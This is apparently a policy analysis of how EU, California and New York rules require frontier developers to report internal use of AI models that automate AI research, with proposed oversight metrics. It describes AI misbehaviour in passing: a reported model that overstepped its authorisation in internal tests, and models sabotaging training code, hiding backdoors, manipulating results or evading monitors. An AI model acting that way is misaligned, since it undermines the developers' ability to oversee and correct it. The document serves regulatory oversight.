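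The phrase "AI systems or AI models" may also contain a loophole. Suppose a company uses its best general-purpose model to build an agent whose only purpose is scientific research. Pistillo suggests that the word "or" could allow the exclusion if either the model or the agent qualifies, although another chapter in the same commentary takes a different view. The company would still have to show that the agent's research was scientific.

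Article 2(8) is easier to apply. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. When a company automates its research, a model already in use helps to build its successor. The exclusion covers work on the successor, such as pre-training and fine-tuning, until the company starts using it, but not the use of the older model, even to launch training runs. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that published an earlier memorandum by Pistillo, reads the article the same way but notes some uncertainty about general-purpose models.

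### Is a research model "essential" to the next product?

Suppose a company never sells a certain model and uses it only to build its next product. If the Commission's 2024 answer is right, a frontier developer can't use the exemption for internal processes, even if the model isn't essential for providing that product. If the answer is wrong, whether the exemption applies depends largely on whether the model is essential.

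The company could argue that providing a service means running it for customers. A model that screens customers' requests for misuse may be essential in that sense, because the service can't run safely without it. A model that wrote training code last spring would not be, because the company could switch it off today without any customer noticing, and the company's engineers could have written the code themselves, only more slowly.

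The AI Office could reply that without the internal model, the product would be different or would not exist yet. This is more persuasive if the internal model also produced training data or graded the new model's answers, because its output then shaped the product directly. The Commission's rules for measuring training compute have a different purpose, but they offer some support because they treat some work by an internal model as part of making the next one. Under the Commission's FAQ, a developer must count the computing power it uses to generate synthetic data as part of the new model's training, unless the data is publicly accessible. It need not count the computing power it used to train the model that generated the data.

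The answer probably also depends on how far automation has gone. If AI only completes lines of code that engineers have started, it would be hard to call the model essential. If AI leads most projects and the remaining staff could no longer ship a product without it, the company could hardly deny that the model is essential. The duty to report would become clearer as automation advanced, but the AI Office would need to know a good deal about the automation to tell whether the duty applied.

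The European Commission does not appear to have said whether a model used to build other models is "essential". In its *General FAQ*, it repeats the word without explaining it and says that each case needs its own assessment. None of the examples that Freshfields lists is a model of this kind. Under the other half of the test, the rules could also cover a model that affects people's rights, even if it is not essential. For example, a research agent that reads conversations with European users to find faults in a chatbot might affect those users' rights.

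Pistillo's main argument also requires someone to use the system in the Union, so a company could try to avoid it by denying its European staff access. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to systems used abroad when people in the Union use the output. Pistillo's example is a laboratory that runs a research agent overseas and shares the results with its European employees. But that clause applies to systems, whereas Model Reports cover models. A company that kept the agent and all its users in California could reasonably argue that it owed no report.

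The European Commission's "essential" test could close this gap. As worded in the Commission's FAQ, the test requires the product or service to be on the EU market but includes no condition on where the internal work takes place. A research agent in California could then count as placed on the EU market because the company sells Europeans a chatbot that it could not have built without the agent.

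### What a Model Report must contain

Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter uses the Act's definition for any term the Act defines, so signing the code doesn't settle the argument about scope. But when a report is due, the code's reporting requirements address research automation more directly than those of either state law.

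Measure 7.1 requires a description of how the company has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Under the code's glossary, "use" covers use by the company itself as well as by others, and "including" introduces the minimum that a report must contain, so a company can't treat model development as an optional example. If its engineers used the model to write training code for a successor, the report should mention it.

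The same measure calls for a description of the versions that the company sells or uses and how their risks and safeguards differ. That would cover a version that lacks the usual refusals and that only the company's own researchers can run. The report must also explain, in general terms, how the company developed the model.

Measure 7.3 requires the company to outline the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI models or systems. The company must also describe how future and more advanced models may differ from its current ones. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a forecast like this. If a developer planned to hand most of its experiments to AI agents, the AI Office could learn of the plan beforehand. But the description need only be "high-level", and the code treats statements about the future as subject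 to change.

The report must also cover risk. Appendix 1.3 lists sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider, including "capabilities to automate AI research and development", the ability to self-improve, access to tools and computing power, and the level of human oversight. A company must take a model's ability to do research into account when it works out what could go wrong, but it doesn't have to conclude that this ability makes the model dangerous, since a source of risk is not itself a risk.

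Every signatory must assess the risk of loss of control, which Appendix 1.4 defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The appendix lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as a possible cause. For this risk, the code requires each signatory to define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. A company could base a tier on research automation, such as whether a model can complete a week-long research project alone, but the code does not require it to.

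A Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, whether or not the company considers that use dangerous. The internal-use summaries in California and New York cover only dangers that meet those states' narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to all this when they signed the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, and only the code requires a Model Report. The Act itself requires technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption among its contents, but does not mention how the company uses the model in its own research.

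### When the report is due

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report only has to explain why the company accepts the risks and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape, so the description of how the company has used the model can arrive up to three weeks after the model goes on the market.

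The developer in the earlier example finishes a model in February, gives it to its researchers in March and starts selling it in September. Its report is due in March if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, and in September if only the release counts. A September report must still describe how the company "has used" the model, so the AI Office would learn about the six months of internal research afterwards. California's transparency report, published at the same time, need not mention that period.

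The two readings differ more for a model that the company never releases. On Pistillo's reading, a report is due when European staff start using the model, and on the narrow reading, no report is ever due. The AI Office might still learn of the model indirectly. If the model helped to build a product, the report on that product has to describe how the company developed the product. If the company plans to use the model to improve the product, the six-month outlook should mention that other AI models will be involved. Neither rule requires the company to name the internal model or say how much of the work it did.

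Measure 7.6 requires a company to update a report when it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Possible reasons include material changes in the model's abilities, the tools it can access, or how the company uses it. Suppose a company that had used a model as a coding assistant started letting it run experiments overnight without supervision. That would be a material change in use, and it would require an update if it undermined the company's case that the risks were acceptable. The company decides whether an update is due and, if so, must finish it within "a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office gets access to the update within five business days after the company approves it.

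A signatory must also provide an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last one, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if it can show that the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. The first exception doesn't mention use, so a company could give an unchanged model to ten times as many researchers and owe no update, unless the wider use undermined its case on risk.

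The European Commission should receive some information before any Model Report. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes 10^25 operations, or once the developer knows that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the number of operations before they start a large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It could therefore know that a model is coming months before anyone uses it. The notification shows that the model exists and is large, but not what work it will do. It is also unclear whether the duty to notify covers a model that the company never means to place on the market, because the *General FAQ* describes it as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market".

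Signatories must also give the AI Office their safety framework, the EU counterpart of the frontier AI framework in the state laws. They must reassess it at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they are about to materially change how they develop models and can foresee that this would make a model's risks unacceptable. Handing research over to AI could be such a change. But a company that thought the risks would remain acceptable could wait for the annual review.

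Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats everything that a company develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, whatever each version is called. A release that looks new to the public may therefore qualify for the later deadline, and outsiders may need unpublished details about its training to know whether it does.

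### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept using the model for further training. OpenAI has signed the EU code, so the case is a practical test of when a Model Report is due.

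Much depends on which pre-training run produced the model. OpenAI had started to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If GPT-6.1 came from the same run, the Commission would regard it as another version of GPT-6 Astra. The version number doesn't show whether it did, since companies also give new names to models they have only trained further.

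If the two are one model, and OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra on the EU market, a Model Report should already exist, and OpenAI would have to consider updating it. Under the code, a model's risks generally include those of the company's most advanced versions and of the versions it uses widely. A version that oversteps its authority in tests could well undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable, even if no customer can use it. OpenAI might answer that the danger came from a version it had decided not to sell, and that its safeguards for internal use were sufficient. If OpenAI made no earlier update, the regular six-month update would be due in early March 2027, unless an exception applied.

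If GPT-6.1 came from a separate pre-training run, it is a new model, and whether OpenAI had to report on it depends on how the law's scope is read. OpenAI intended to release it, so it should at least have notified the Commission that the model existed. The Model Report would have been due at release, so on the narrow reading, OpenAI no longer had to send one once it shelved the release.

On Pistillo's reading, whether a report is due depends on what "further training" means. If OpenAI is only training GPT-6.1 further, perhaps to correct the behaviour found in the tests, that is development work under Article 2(8) and no report is due. If staff use GPT-6.1 to write code, produce data or grade answers for another model, they are using it as a research tool, and a report would be due once staff in the EU had access. Even if no staff in the EU had access, the AI Office could argue that GPT-6.1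 was essential to a product OpenAI sells in Europe.

The code also limits what a signatory may do with a model that it doesn't release. Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the code covers GPT-6.1 and OpenAI cancels the release, the company must still decide that internal use is safe enough, or add safeguards and assess the risks again. On the narrow reading, the AI Office might learn of that decision only from the report on a later product that GPT-6.1 had helped to build.

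## Could a truthful report leave research automation out?

A truthful report could leave out research automation under California and New York law, because both states ask about catastrophic risk from internal use but not about how much work the models do. A developer that hands a quarter of its research to AI and honestly thinks the danger is low may report only that the danger is low. How legally safe this omission is depends mostly on how the state defines catastrophic risk and what the developer has promised in its own framework.

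### Handing over work is not a catastrophic risk

Both acts define a catastrophic risk as one involving mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The incident must be one in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

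A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. If an automated laboratory pulled so far ahead that its rivals lost most of their market value, that loss would not be a catastrophe under either act.

The definition doesn't mention automated research. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to design experiments, run them and train a better model overnight, with no person involved at any stage of the work. The agent hasn't evaded anyone's control, because it did what it was told. The lack of oversight doesn't bring it within the definition either, because writing training code isn't a crime. A company could hand nearly all day-to-day direction of its research to an obedient model without the model ever evading its control.

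The EU code is broader here. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists the risks that each set of rules covers. The EU list has "loss of control" where California's has AI systems evading control. People can lose control of a model through neglect, without the model evading anything, for instance because nobody on the staff understands the training code any longer.

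Research automation can still count under the state laws as a step towards a catastrophe. An agent that is allowed to edit code and launch training runs has more chances to disable a monitor than one that only suggests the next line of code, so wider use can raise the risk of evasion.

The definition might also cover research automation less directly, because it refers to a developer's use of "a frontier model" and to an incident involving "a frontier model" without requiring them to be the same model. If a research agent helped to build a successor that later taught someone to make a pathogen, the company's use of the agent could have contributed materially to the resulting deaths. On that reading, an assessment of internal use should consider what the research agent is building. A developer would probably answer that the successor gets its own assessment, and that the company's engineers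 would have built it anyway. The text allows the wider reading, but the argument gets weaker with every step between the research and the harm.

Anthropic seems to regard automated research as a separate danger. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company's proposal for regulation named four categories of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control over autonomous systems, and AI that automates its own research and development. The state definition has rough counterparts for the first three but none for the last. If loss of control already covered automated research, Anthropic would have had little reason to list it separately.

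### No assessment, no summary

A developer must summarize "any" assessment it conducts, but neither act sets a deadline for conducting one. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither law explicitly requires particular tests, so it is unclear how much testing a company must do to comply.

The duty to assess comes from the company's own framework, which must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use. A company could hardly comply by writing that it doesn't assess this risk, and it is bound by whatever it does write. Kodama and Chen put California's maximum fine for breaking a framework commitment at $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations.

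A company's reporting duty therefore depends on the details of its promise. A company that has promised to assess internal use every quarter must do so and send the results. Another company might promise to assess a model only when it reaches a certain level of capability. Its staff could then use a model just below that level for most of their research, and the company would have nothing to send. An official at OES who received nothing could not tell whether the company had made no assessment or had missed its deadline. The DFS office could deal with this by requiring a developer to file a short statement when it has made no assessment.

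### What companies put in their frameworks

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic published its framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major developer to do so. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control, but its description does not list automated research as a separate category. Sabotage is the closest category, because a model that writes training code could deliberately put a fault in it, and would have more chances to do so as it wrote more code.

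Anthropic also has a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary and which may go further than the law requires. Anthropic argues that SB 53 ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", which is true of commitments in the framework SB 53 requires. But a company that promised to track research automation only in a voluntary policy could drop the promise without breaking SB 53, as long as it didn't mislead anyone about the risk.

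Other developers' policies are poor guides to how much research AI is doing because they use capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Meta and xAI, and lists these thresholds as a common element. A capability threshold is the level at which an ability would pose a severe risk and call for new safeguards. If a company set a threshold for automated research and announced that its model had passed it, the announcement would be the same whether the model then led 1% or 90% of the company's projects.

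A framework could also track how staff use a model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is sample text for developers that want to meet both the EU code and SB 53. It lists "automating AI research and development" among the capabilities to consider when choosing which risks to assess. It also offers a practical way to judge when internal use becomes extensive. Its hypothetical developer runs quick tests before giving a model to new teams, giving it new tools, or using it "to run significant internal operations". The developer tests again after each phase of further training.

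A company that adopted these triggers would catch most sudden expansions but could miss a slow one. If the same teams kept the same tools but checked the model's work less closely, only the phrase about significant operations might apply, and "significant" is as vague as "extensively". METR leaves a blank where each company should justify its choice of triggers, and doesn't claim that the sample is good enough to make risks acceptable.

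### Three gaps, and the final text

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how these laws treat internal use: unclear scope, fixed assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information. They wrote in January 2026, two months before Governor Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act. But they already accounted for the amendment's main features, such as the register of developers, so their analysis mostly fits the final act.

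Their complaint about scope is that neither state defines "extensive" internal use, and the final texts still don't. But the word matters less than they suggest, because it appears only in the part of the framework about reviewing safeguards before a wide internal rollout. The duty to send summaries has no such condition, so if a company assesses the risk from ten engineers using a model, it must summarise that assessment. A narrow definition of "extensively" would still let the company put off the review that might have led to an assessment.

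Kwon and Casper describe two possible replacements, without recommending either. A regulator could ask whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with fewer safeguards than usual. Or the regulator could set a limit on the total computing power that a company spends running the model. The questions about reliance and access suit research automation better, but the regulator would have to trust the company's answers. Computing power is easier to verify but less informative, since a company might use a lot of it to label data and very little to plan experiments. The DFS office could probably adopt either test under its power to make rules, which OES lacks.

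They illustrate the problem of changing systems with a hypothetical model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company need not disclose anything until the next quarterly summary if it considers each change immaterial.

The wording of the acts makes this gap wider than Kwon and Casper describe. Neither act requires a company to say how much an internal model must change before it needs a new assessment. Both require the framework to explain when a model has changed enough "to require disclosures", which Kwon and Casper treat as an extra trigger alongside the quarterly summaries, but those disclosures are the public transparency reports due at release.

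Kwon and Casper point out that a model can also go from an experiment to something the whole staff depends on without a clear moment of deployment. This may be the bigger problem for research automation, because engineers who have used a model for months without trouble tend to give it longer tasks and read less of its output. A rule about changes to models would not apply, because the model is still the one the company assessed.

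New York's final text offers some help with the last gap, regulators' lack of information, but California's offers almost none. Both states ask for summaries but not for the test data, methods or logs behind them, so officials have to rely on the company's description. New York's register will identify the companies but not the models they run internally, though the DFS office can at least consider requiring more. The options Kwon and Casper set out, again without recommending them, include requiring the underlying evaluation data and setting criteria for an adequate assessment.

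They also describe a circular problem, in which a regulator needs information before it knows what to ask for. Their example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which officials could demand code, training data and model weights, but only from developers they already knew about. The DFS office will know who the big developers are, but it might not know that research automation had risen at one of them. Without some sign of the rise, it would have little reason to ask.

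### A hypothetical: from 1% to 26% in six months

In January, AI leads 1% of research tasks at an invented company, Developer X. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a short brief while a person supervises. By the end of June, AI leads 26% of tasks. (Anthropic reported 26% for August 2026; everything else in this example is invented.) Developer X assesses the risk from internal use each quarter, as its framework requires, and concludes in good faith that the risk is low.

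In July it could send this summary:

> We assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of our frontier models between April and June. We tested our most capable internal model for sabotage, deception and attempts to avoid monitoring, and reviewed the alerts from our monitoring system. We found no evidence that any model had evaded our control or tried to. The safeguards described in our frontier AI framework remained in place. We judge the risk to be low, as we did last quarter.

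Or it could send this one, about the same assessment:

> We assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of our frontier models between April and June. The share of our research tasks led by AI rose from 1% in January to 26% by the end of June. Our models are now allowed to start small training runs without a person's approval. Reviewers used to read all the work from AI-led tasks and now read about a fifth of it. We therefore repeated our sabotage tests with the models' new permissions and added automatic checks on the work that nobody reads. We found no evidence that any model had evaded our control or tried to. We judge the risk to be low.

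Every sentence in both summaries is true. An official who read the detailed summary would know that the company's research had changed a lot in six months, and could ask whether the automatic checks were any good. But the short summary might be almost identical to the one from January.

Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the ban isn't limited to published documents. If the short summary had claimed that staff were checking the models' work as before, it would have been false. The phrase "as we did last quarter" is a less clear case, because it could suggest that nothing important had changed. Developer X would reply that it was comparing levels of risk. It could also rely on the exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A cautious lawyer would delete the phrase, which would make the summary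 legally safer but even less informative.

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that reporting needs to be "Mandatory, standardized, and objective". The summaries are mandatory, but their contents aren't standardized, so two companies in the same position could send these two versions. An official who compared them might conclude that only one company had automated its research.

### Must a sound assessment describe the work?

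Someone defending the laws could reply that Developer X can't assess loss of control properly without looking at what its models do. Suppose the company carries out 1,000 research tasks a month, and its reviewers have time to read the full output of 50. In January, AI leads 10 tasks and the reviewers read all of them. In June, it leads 260 and they read 19%. If a model hid a fault in the training code during one of these tasks, the reviewers would have read the output containing it in January, but by June it could be in any of the 210 tasks a month they don't read. An assessment that ignored this change would be poor, even if the model did well in tests.

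This is a good reply to a company whose case for safety depends on supervision. It is less convincing if the company argues that its model isn't capable of serious sabotage, since that argument rests mainly on tests of the model, and the results might be the same at 1% and at 26%. Most companies would probably combine the two arguments, but they will find it harder to rely on a lack of ability as models become more capable. Assessments should then cover permissions, supervision and the amount of work AI does in more detail.

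But the states receive only a summary. Developer X's assessment might contain forty pages on how its researchers use AI, and the short version above would still be an accurate account of its conclusions. An official at OES could ask whether those conclusions depended on people reading the models' work, but SB 53 gives the office no power to make the company answer.

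## Which figures would show how far research is automated?

Developer X's detailed summary was useful because of a few figures, such as the share of tasks that AI led and the share of that work that people still read. None of the laws lists the figures a developer should report, but researchers have begun to do so. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, and two later papers turn similar measures into reports that a developer could file under the California, New York and EU rules.

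No single metric can show how far research is automated, because a company can double its spending on computers without automating anything, and its researchers can hand most of their work to AI without anyone losing a job. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together. They also distinguish how much research AI does from how well people oversee it, and use "oversight gap" to mean the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. More automation can widen this gap if AI produces more work than people can check, or narrow it if AI takes over routine coding and researchers use the time saved for review.

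Five of the fourteen metrics come from experiments, such as research benchmarks or tests of whether a company's monitoring catches a model told to sabotage a project. The rest describe what happens in the company's own work.

### Spending and computing power

Capital's share of research spending is the easiest metric to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

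Total spending includes salaries and other costs as well as computing. If AI takes over work that people did, a company should spend more on computing relative to staff, and computing's share of the total should rise. Companies already record these costs for budgets and taxes.

Suppose Developer X spends $1 billion on research in the first quarter: $600 million on computing, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else. Its capital share is 60%. By the third quarter, its computing costs have doubled to $1.2 billion and its other costs haven't changed, so its capital share is 1,200 ÷ 1,600, or 75%. The table shows three ways this could have happened. All the numbers are invented, and "inference" means running a trained model.

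| | Inference for research ($ million) | Training and experiments ($ million) | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 60 | 540 | 60% |
| Third quarter, if AI agents took over more work | 480 | 720 | 75% |
| Third quarter, if the company only trained bigger models | 60 | 1,140 | 75% |
| Third quarter, if computing prices doubled | 120 | 1,080 | 75% |

Research automation increased only in the first of the three third-quarter cases. The capital share can also stay the same when automation increases. For example, if computing prices halved while the company used twice as much computing to run research agents and train models, the share would remain at 60%.

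Another metric, the distribution of computing power, would distinguish these cases. The company would count the operations it uses for each activity, including training, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. At constant prices, operations for internal inference would have risen eightfold in the case where agents took over more work, and not at all in the other two. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with inference for customers, since both tend to rise when a company grows. This metric can also be misleading, because internal inference could fall while automation rises if a new model does the same work with a tenth of the computing power.

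### Researchers' time and decisions

Chan and colleagues also propose software that tracks how researchers spend their time by sorting what is on their screens into categories. If researchers spent less time writing code and designing experiments, and more time instructing AI and reviewing its output, that would be strong evidence of automation. The same data would show how much time goes into oversight. But the software can't distinguish close reading from scrolling, and it doesn't record time spent thinking away from the desk. A change in company priorities could also change how people spend their time without any new automation. Staff might also reasonably object to being watched.

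Headcount is simpler to collect but easier to misread. It could fall because AI has replaced some researchers or because the company is short of money. It could also hold steady while AI takes over much of the work. As long as some step still needs people, AI can make each researcher more valuable, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it automates the last step.

To find out whether AI is starting to set the research agenda, a company could survey staff whenever it makes a major decision, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams. The survey would ask whether AI supplied analysis, drafted the memo, generated the options, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. If the last became more common, it would suggest that AI was directing research as well as carrying it out. The answers would be subjective, and staff might play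 down AI's part to protect their reputations.

A permission list shows what AI systems may do and whose approval they need, for example to change production code, start a training run or open sensitive data. If AI systems can take more actions without approval, the company has probably automated more of its research and needs better oversight. But the formal rules may not match practice, since a company could require a person to approve every training run and that person could approve them all without reviewing them.

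### Mistakes and sabotage

In an oversight retrospective, a company goes back over a random sample of work that AI produced, such as code changes or analyses of experiments. It records whether a person reviewed each piece, what defects were found, when they were found, and how serious they were. A rising defect rate suggests a widening oversight gap. To find the cause, the company has to compare work that received the same level of review.

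Developer X's reviewers read all 10 AI-led tasks a month in January, but only 50 of 260 in June. Suppose that serious defects survive in 2% of the tasks they read and 10% of those they don't. The overall defect rate in January is 2%. In June, the company can expect 1 defect among the 50 tasks that people read and 21 among the other 210. That makes 22 in 260, or about 8.5%. The rate has more than quadrupled although the model makes no more mistakes than before, because people check less of its work. If the rate had risen among tasks that people read just as carefully as before, the likelier explanation would be that the work itself had become harder to get right. (Ten tasks a month would be far too few to measure a 2% rate, so a real company would need a bigger sample.)

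Retrospectives can undercount defects because a company finds only those that its tests and reviewers catch, and checks designed around human errors may miss the kinds that AI makes. Experts may also disagree about whether a research analysis is defective, which makes it hard to compare companies.

In an AI subversion incident, a model tries to undermine real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. For each incident, the company would record the task, how much autonomy the model had, how staff found out, and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. More incidents, or worse ones, would mean the research needs closer oversight, even if every attempt failed.

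The raw count of incidents is hard to interpret. A company that gives its models ten times as much work might see ten times as many incidents with no change in how the models behave, so the count should be compared with the amount of work. Better monitoring would also raise the count, and a model that hid its actions well would lower it. A company could report zero incidents because none occurred or because it failed to notice them.

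Chan and colleagues single out four metrics for confidential reporting to governments: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power, and capital share. These are a sensible choice for research automation because they cover who makes decisions, what goes wrong and how money is spent. But most of them record automation only after it has happened.

### Fifteen questions about internal models

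Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposal partly for the reports that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code require. It has fifteen questions in four groups: capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The capabilities questions include how internal models score on research benchmarks and how much their abilities differ from those of public models. The safeguards questions cover monitoring and whether anyone has tried to defeat it. Under governance, a company would say which uses it forbids, who has access to the models, and what it plans to do if a model behaves worryingly.

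The usage questions are the most directly relevant to research automation. They cover what kinds of task the models do, how long the models usually run without a person steering them (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The training pipeline is the code and data that produce the next model, so a fault there can pass into every later version.

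If the time models work without human steering rose from minutes to days, that would suggest people were handing over much larger pieces of research. It could also mean that a model was monitoring for crashed jobs overnight, so reports would also need to cover which tasks the models do.

The proportion of changes that an expert reviews seems harder to misread, but it can stay the same while reviewers pay less attention. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. They excluded accounts that submit changes in bulk through automation. People reviewed about 80% of the remaining changes with no detected AI use, roughly the same as in early 2024, but by June 2026 they were writing fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines. On changes with signs of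 AI use, comments had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level.

There may be fewer comments partly because the code needed fewer, and open-source projects differ from the big laboratories. But there are signs of the same problem inside those companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". A developer could truthfully report that people review 80% of its changes even if most of those reviews take a few seconds, so it makes sense to also ask how people review them, as Charnock and colleagues do.

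Companies could misread their question about computing power. It asks what share of internal inference goes to "internally deployed" models, which they define to include released models that the company uses for research. Under this definition, a company would report how much of its internal AI use goes into research and related work, which would be very informative. The figure would be much less useful if a company took the term to mean unreleased models, because the company could automate its research with a model it also sells and the figure would hardly change. A regulator that adopted this question would need to state the definition explicitly.

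Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies begin with four of the fifteen questions, which they think offer the most benefit for the least burden. These cover worrying behaviour and the planned response, how capabilities differ from those of public models, safeguards, and the share of pipeline changes that experts review. Only the last measures how people and AI divide the work. A company could answer all four without saying how long its models run alone or how much computing power they use, so a regulator interested in research automation should ask for both figures too.

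One proposal would require a company to report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changes significantly. It favors a separate periodic report over a section in the document that accompanies a release, because some internal research never contributes to a particular product. It acknowledges that significant changes may be frequent and that companies might rush their reports.

### One report for three sets of rules

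Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, offer a single format for all three sets of rules. They ask a company to explain why a model is safe to use internally, much as an investigator might ask whether a suspect had the means, the motive and the opportunity. The suspect might be a model acting on its own, or an employee misusing one. Their main indicators are these:

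| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting on its own | General and research benchmarks; measures of real contribution to research; ability to reason covertly | Tests that tempt a model to misbehave; cheating on tasks; evidence from the model's inner workings; logs of past misbehaviour | Uses and permissions; monitoring; security tests; trials in which a model tries to defeat the safeguards |
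| An employee or contractor | Help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what public models give; resistance to attempts to bypass refusals | Vetting; security violations; figures on staff flagged as risks | Number of people at each level of access; logging; preventive controls; defences against manipulation by outsiders |

Under "means," a company would compare the computing power used for experiments that AI designed and coded with the computing power used for experiments that people did. It would also compare its spending on inference for research with its researchers' salaries. This second comparison is a more precise version of capital share because it leaves out the cost of training runs. Under "opportunity," the company would describe what its models do, including any role in high-stakes decisions, and how much AI-written code goes into production systems without human review.

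A company has a reason to report these figures if they are part of its safety argument. Delaney and colleagues think that arguments based on a lack of means are the most likely to fail over time, because models keep improving. If Developer X can no longer argue that its model is incapable of sabotage, it has to rely more on the model's motives or lack of opportunity. To show that the model has little opportunity, it has to describe what the model is allowed to do and who checks it.

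Under this format, a company that leaves out a listed type of evidence should explain why, since a regulator otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. The company should also present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion. Developer X's short summary would be incomplete under these rules.

A system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If a change has undermined the earlier case for an in-scope system's safety, the developer should send an update within 14 days. Otherwise it reports every three months.

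Delaney and colleagues' scope test could leave out the change that matters most here, which is AI doing a larger share of the research. Suppose a company releases its best model and, over the next six months, hands a quarter of its research over to that model. The model is no more capable than the public version and has the same safeguards. The company might still have to report the change, because Delaney and colleagues include "expanded access" in their definition of internal use, but their scope test doesn't list it. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by asking companies to report new uses in research even when the earlier safety case still holds.

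The two proposals also disagree about using comparisons to justify internal AI use. Delaney and colleagues would let a company argue that its internal use adds little to the risk that publicly available systems already pose. Charnock and colleagues worry that developers could excuse their own practices by pointing to rivals with weaker ones. An absolute figure is safer for research automation, because a company may be no worse than its competitors while all of them are handing research to AI faster than they can check it.

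### What the laws require now

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their format goes beyond the legal minimum. The table below compares the main figures with the legal texts. It assumes that the EU code requires a Model Report, though this is uncertain for a model that a company never releases. "Arguably required" means that the text doesn't name the information but supports a demand for it.

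| Information | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of research spending | Not required | Not required |
| Computing power used for internal inference | Not required | Not required |
| Researchers' use of time | Not required | Not required |
| Number of researchers | Not required | Not required |
| Kinds of research task that models do | Not required | Required, as part of the description of how the company has used the model |
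| AI's part in high-stakes research decisions | Not required | Arguably required, as a use in developing models |
| How long models run without steering | Not required | Arguably required, because the company must consider the level of human oversight |
| Share of training-pipeline changes that experts review | Not required | Arguably required, for the same reason |
| What models may do without approval | Not required in California; arguably required in New York, whose framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles internal risk | Arguably required, because the company must consider access to tools and human oversight |
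| Defects in AI-generated work | Not required | Arguably required, if the company's case on risk relies on human review |
| AI subversion incidents | Required only if the event is a critical safety incident | Required only if the event is a serious incident |
| Safeguards for internal use | Required in the public framework, in general terms | Required |

The states require almost none of the figures that would measure research automation. The EU code requires a description of the work and arguably some account of supervision, but a company could meet both requirements without giving any figures. It could write "Our models write and review code under human oversight", which would be true whether the figure was 1% or 26%. New York's DFS office could try to use its rule-making power to require some of these figures, and it could take its questions from the proposals.

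Only incident reports cover particular events. California requires a large frontier developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, and to state the incident's date and nature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A failed attempt to tamper with one experiment would be worth including in a count of subversion incidents, but it may be too minor for such a report.

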